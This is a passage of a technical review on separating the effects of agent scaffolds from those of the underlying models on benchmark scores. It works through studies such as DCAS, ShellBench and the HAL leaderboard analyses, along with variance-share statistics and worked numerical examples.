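*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares scaffolds on ten long scenarios, such as building a game in stages. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the paper's own scaffold and 71.3% in Anthropic's agent development kit, a gain of 20.5 points. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's kit.

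Claude's gain may come from training for Anthropic's kit, but the kit may also be well designed, since two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, gained 10.6 and 8.6 points in it too. Li and colleagues suggest that the two models' makers may also have optimised them for the kit. There are only ten scenarios, so one scenario going from complete failure to complete success raises the average by 10 points.

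Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, provide stronger evidence, because they tested open models before and after training. One of them, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, had learned from recorded sessions in OpenHands. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 24.5 |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 19.2 |
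| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 8.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 6.4 |

Much of the improvement from training carried over to Claude Code, but little carried over to the other two scaffolds. OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 11.2 points before training and by 29.3 afterwards. About 18 points of the final gap therefore come from the training, and anyone who tested only the trained model would have attributed them to the design of OpenHands. This split is approximate because the OpenHands scores come from earlier publications and the others from new runs.

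The mismatch can be as simple as a difference in punctuation and layout. Another model trained for coding agents scored 52.6% in OpenHands but 8.4% in OpenCode, because OpenCode could not parse the format of the model's tool calls.

### Separating fit from design

Outsiders cannot test a closed model as it was before its agent training, but they can run each company's models in the other company's product. Suppose a score is the sum of the model's ability, the scaffold's design and the fit between them. Subtracting a model's Codex score from its Claude Code score cancels the model's ability. Subtracting this difference for a GPT model from the difference for a Claude model then cancels the scaffolds' designs, leaving only fit.

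*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores needed for this calculation. They tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, with nine attempts per task. The results include Pi, a lighter open-source scaffold without built-in subagents or task lists.

| Backbone | Claude Code | Codex | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
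| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.6% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 37.4% | 35.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 63.6% | 62.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.1% | 21.3% | 19.7% |

On average, the Claude models scored 2.7 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, and the GPT models scored 8.6 points lower:

**2.7 − (−8.6) = 11.3 points**

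This total adds the effects for both companies, so on average a model scores half that amount, or between 5 and 6 points, higher in its maker's product than in the rival's. The advantage over Pi is smaller, at 2.7 points for the Claude models in Claude Code and 0.7 for the GPT models in Codex.

Most of the 11.3 points come from the GPT models' low scores in Claude Code. The Claude models did about as well in Codex as in Pi. Kimi K3.1 Pro and both DeepSeek models had their best scores in Claude Code, so it does not handicap every outside model. The GPT models may have learned behavior that works poorly in Claude Code, or the connection between them may be at fault.

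Grading can also add to such gaps. In the restaurant task, eight of GPT-6.1 Sol's nine attempts in Codex failed only because the answer did not name its source files. In OpenClaw, another scaffold, one of nine failed for that reason alone.

Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan a similar crossing of models and agents in *Skill Roulette*, with 20,400 trials. They will run Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, and measure how often the agent opens a relevant instruction file. Claude Code and Codex do not natively accept each other's models, so a service will translate the messages in those two pairings. Sending the native pairings through the same service would show how much the translation affects the results.

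In a further test, an experimenter could rename Claude Code's tools and change their input format while keeping their functions the same, then run Claude and GPT models with both versions. If only the Claude models did worse after the change, that would be good evidence that they were trained for the original format.

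## Scaffold and model shares of the variation in scores

With scores from enough models and scaffolds, researchers can divide the variation into shares associated with the model and with the scaffold. Two analyses from 2026 did this and seem to disagree. In a study of scientific agents, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. In an analysis of a public leaderboard, scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did.

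Both results can be right, because the share of variation depends on which models and scaffolds a study includes. The first study compared two similar scaffolds on three very different models, while the second compared many dissimilar scaffolds and held price constant. A share of variation does not measure how much a scaffold adds to a model.

### Two scaffolds in eight scientific fields

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by agents in eight fields. The tasks ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, and the scaffolds were ReAct and tool calling. Both scaffolds are simple loops with the same tools, and they differ mainly in whether the model writes its actions as text or as structured requests.

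The analysis had two stages. The first estimated what each model knew and how well it reasoned in each field, using multiple-choice questions separate from the agent tasks. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together:

**P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))**

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. Ability varied greatly between fields. On reasoning questions about ion identification, Claude scored 70% and GPT-4o 30%, but all three models scored 95% on those about molecular simulation.

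The second stage used a regression to predict the log-odds of success on the agent tasks. Its main inputs were the two ability estimates, the scaffold, the level of detail in the tool descriptions, the field and difficulty level, and the individual task. The weight on each ability could differ between fields and difficulty levels. Ríos-García and colleagues chose this version from eight candidates because it best predicted results left out of the fit. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, field and difficulty for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the tool descriptions for 0.1%. In an appendix, knowledge and reasoning together account for 45.2%.

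The scaffold's share was small in all eight versions of the regression. Together, the scaffold and two other minor inputs accounted for less than 4% of the variation in scores, while the model accounted for 31% to 46%.

The label "reasoning ability" is less well supported. For each field and difficulty level, the regression could adjust an average level, a weight on knowledge and a weight on reasoning. With only three models, these three numbers can reproduce almost any pattern of average scores, although the method limited this flexibility by pulling the weights towards common values. The 41.4% therefore shows that these three models performed very differently, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning caused the difference.

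The regression also left out an effect that is easy to see in the raw scores. The averages below give equal weight to the 17 combinations of field and difficulty in the paper's table of whole-task scores:

| Backbone | ReAct | Tool calling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% | −2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% | +28 |

Changing the scaffold barely affected two of the models but moved GPT-OSS from last place to second. The model accounts for 77% of the variation in these six averages, the scaffold for 5%, and the interaction between them for 18%. None of the eight regressions had a term for this interaction, so the 1.5% reflects only the scaffold's average effect.

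Formatting errors probably explain much of the jump. They affected 41% of GPT-OSS's runs, compared with 6.2% of GPT-4o's and 0.5% of Claude's. Common errors were invalid tool requests and missing closing tags in ReAct's text format, and the software did not try to repair them. A scaffold that tolerated these errors might have helped GPT-OSS a lot.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot fix the agents' poor scientific reasoning. Their best evidence comes from a separate experiment that started agents partway through a successful earlier run. One or two successful steps were enough to raise the success rate when the task was to build a machine-learning model. On tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. But the researchers did not test planners, reviewers or groups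 of agents, so the study provides little evidence of how much those would help.

### The leaderboard regression

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs agents on shared infrastructure and publishes their accuracy and cost. Its first large release, by Kapoor and colleagues, covered 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. On most benchmarks, models ran both in a scaffold built for that benchmark and in a general-purpose scaffold, where the model takes every action by writing Python code.

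In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the leaderboard's results for 18 models. They started with a regression that contained neither models nor scaffolds:

**log-odds of accuracy = constant + b × log(price) + benchmark**

A regression on price and benchmark accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores, after a penalty for the number of terms (adjusted R² = 0.519). Adding a term for each scaffold to this regression raised the adjusted R² more than adding a term for each model did. Adding both sets of terms one after the other gave similar results in either order.

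The regression holds price constant, so its result is about value for money and not accuracy alone. A scaffold that achieves the same accuracy for a tenth of the money looks much better, although it solves no more tasks. Price depends on the scaffold as well as the model, because the scaffold determines how many tokens the model uses. Expensive models also tend to be better, so the price term can absorb part of the difference between models before the model terms enter.

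The regression also treats scaffolds more flexibly than models. Most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so their effects could be fitted to that benchmark. The regression gives each model a single effect across all benchmarks, even if the model was good at programming and poor at browsing the web. This gives the scaffold terms an advantage in explaining the scores.

Log-odds give extra weight to changes in very low scores, so an improvement from 1% to 4% counts for more than one from 40% to 70%. This matters on benchmarks such as SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems on which every model in the leaderboard data scored below 10%.

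When a model had run at both a high and an unspecified reasoning setting in the same scaffold, Gundlach and colleagues kept the more accurate run. A model's results in two scaffolds could therefore come from different settings, so some score differences may reflect the reasoning setting as well as the scaffold.

The leaderboard still contains some large scaffold effects. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general one at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold per year. They add that the specialist scaffolds would have looked far better against a different baseline, such as a scaffold with no tools.

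The effects of scaffolds also differed between models. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, the specialist scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. The model rankings under the two scaffolds had a Kendall correlation of only 0.17, so a random pair of models kept the same order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Starace also found, in a separate GAIA experiment, that a scaffold's effect depended on the model.

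### How the choice of models and scaffolds sets the shares

An invented example shows how one set of scores can support either conclusion. Three models run in two similar loops and in a planner, with these results:

| Backbone | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 24% | 50% |
| Medium | 30% | 34% | 60% |
| Large | 80% | 84% | 50% |

Suppose a researcher tests only Small and Medium, each in Loop 1 and the planner. The four scores are 20, 50, 30 and 60, and their average is 40. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances from that average, which is 400 + 100 + 100 + 400 = 1,000.

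The two models average 35 and 45, each 5 points from the overall average, so the model accounts for 4 × 5² = 100. The two scaffolds average 25 and 55, each 15 points away, so the scaffold accounts for 4 × 15² = 900. The shares are 10% for the model and 90% for the scaffold.

Other selections from the same table give very different shares:

| Models tested | Scaffolds tested | Model share | Scaffold share | Interaction |
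|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Loop 1 and Loop 2 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Small and Medium | Loop 1 and planner | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Small and Large | Loop 1 and planner | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| All three | All three | 60% | 3% | 37% |

The study of scientific agents resembles the first selection, since its models differ greatly and its scaffolds are similar. The leaderboard analysis is closer to the second, since its scaffolds differ and adjusting for price makes its models more alike.

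In the third selection, the scaffold's share is zero even though it changes both scores by 30 points. The planner raises Small from 20% to 50% and lowers Large from 80% to 50%, so its average effect is zero and all of its influence is in the interaction. The interaction belongs to neither factor alone, because saying that the planner's value depends on the model is equivalent to saying that the gap between the models depends on the scaffold. One source of interactions in practice is a company training its model inside its own product.

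Some studies nevertheless assign the interaction to either the scaffold or the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests models and scaffolds on medical tasks, defines the "harness share" as the scaffold's average effect plus the interaction. By that definition, the scaffold share in the planner comparison with Small and Large is 50% instead of zero. The same rule would give the models a share of 100%, so the two shares would add up to 150%. *MedicalHarness* also reports the interaction separately, which avoids this confusion.

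With real scores, the shares can depend just as much on which scaffolds are included. In the customer-service test by Zhang and colleagues, where ReAct came last with every model, the scaffold accounts for 70% of the variation and the model for 19%. Without ReAct, the scaffold's share falls to 21% and the model's rises to 56%, which reverses their order. These percentages are rough because each score covers only 15 tasks.

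### Whether scaffolds agree on the best model

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) tested how far conclusions about models carry over from one scaffold to another. It used 29,923 HAL runs, with 13 scaffolds and 54 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations.

Their measure of agreement is inter-scaffold reliability. With many tasks, it is approximately

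**M / (M + I)**

where M is the variation between models that persists across scaffolds and I is the interaction between models and scaffolds. A value near 1 means that different scaffolds rank the models in nearly the same order. A value near 0 means that a ranking from one scaffold says little about the ranking from another.

The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. Consistent differences between models made up only 0.9% of the variation on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 11.3% on CORE-Bench, so a small interaction between model and scaffold was enough to reorder the models. The low estimate for web browsing therefore does not necessarily mean that its scaffolds had unusually large effects.

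Gundlach and colleagues found a negative correlation between the model rankings from two CORE-Bench scaffolds, CORE-Agent and Claude Code. That comparison covers only Claude models, while the reliability estimate draws on 34 model configurations and three scaffolds. Two scaffolds can give similar rankings across a wide set of models and still rank one company's models differently.

The reliability estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench. On some benchmarks, few configurations ran in more than one scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, only two of the 24 configurations ran in both scaffolds. The data also include the few-shot tau-bench scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues had rejected because of leaked examples.

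Across the whole leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues found no sign that either scaffolds or models mattered more on average. The standard deviation of the average effects, in log-odds, was 0.79 for scaffolds and 0.78 for models, though the scaffold figure was much less certain, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.74. The analysis used the same leaderboard as *Just a Wrapper?*, but it did not hold price constant and it included separate terms for interactions. That paper's finding that scaffolds explain more of the variation than models therefore depends on the method as well as the data.

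Scaffolds had a larger effect on which tasks an agent solved. If one scaffold solves the first six of ten tasks and another solves the last six, both score 60% but share only two successes. Hardy and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of such task-specific effects at 1.03 for scaffolds and 0.88 for models. They put the probability that scaffolds have the larger task-specific effect at 84%, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

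Solving different tasks does not in itself make a scaffold better on average, so a user could benefit from such differences only if they can tell in advance which scaffold will work on each task.

The shares also depend on the statistical method. Hardy and colleagues estimated them in five ways:

| Method | SWE-bench Mini: scaffold | SWE-bench Mini: model | All benchmarks: scaffold | All benchmarks: model |
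|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24.6% | 5.6% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Bayesian linear | 64.5% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Logistic | 10.3% | 27.2% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Bayesian logistic | 26.0% | 14.2% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Distance-based | 7.3% | 11.9% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The linear methods treat success and failure as ordinary numbers, while the logistic ones work in log-odds. The Bayesian versions average over all plausible values, including very large scaffold effects, which data from only two scaffolds can't rule out. The distance-based method makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the scaffold's share ranges from 7% to 65% depending on the method, and the methods differ on whether the scaffold or the model matters more. Hardy and colleagues take such differences to mean that the benchmark has too little data to answer the question.

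In the Bayesian logistic analysis, differences between benchmarks account for 30% of the variation in scores across the whole leaderboard, and differences between tasks within a benchmark account for another 30%. The scaffold's share is only 4%, partly because the leaderboard mixes very easy tasks with very hard ones.

Adding more tasks would do little to separate the models from their scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues measured the reliability of model rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise that reliability by at most 0.10 on any benchmark, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. More scaffolds are needed, because new tasks would still run in the same two or three. Rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold) are already reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. The leaderboard is therefore much better for choosing between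 the systems it tested than for comparing the models inside them.

### Why a share is not a gain

A variance share measures how much of the spread in a collection of scores is associated with the choice of model or the choice of scaffold. This helps an evaluator decide whether to test more models, scaffolds or tasks. Unlike a gain, it requires no baseline.

The scaffold's share can be zero even when every scaffold helps a lot. If each scaffold in a study added 40 points to a plain call, they would all score the same. Neither of the two 2026 analyses included a plain call as a baseline. In the study of scientific agents, both scaffolds let the model use laboratory tools and see the results, so the 1.5% does not include the value of having such a loop.

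Shares also don't distinguish gains from losses, because a scaffold that lowers every score by 20 points adds as much variation as one that raises every score by 20. And because variation is a sum of squares, shares exaggerate differences in the size of effects. The share for reasoning ability (41.4%) is about 28 times the share for the scaffold (1.5%), but its typical effect is only about five times as large.

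Scaffolds can account for a small share of the variation in scores and still have a large effect on one model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a single model whose score on SWE-bench Verified Mini differs by nearly 48 points between scaffolds. That is the largest difference for any model on the leaderboard, whereas a variance share summarises all the models. Neither figure predicts how much the same change of scaffold would affect another model's score.

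The scaffold's share of the variation also does not separate the effect of its design from the effects of the tokens, tools and examples that come with it. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for price using a single average relationship between price and accuracy, which is not the same as giving a simple baseline the same budget. Hardy and colleagues say that their data cannot support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another.

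An experiment can estimate both the scaffold and model shares of the variation in scores and the gains from scaffolds if it runs every model in every scaffold, as *MedicalHarness* does, and includes a simple baseline with the same tools and budget.
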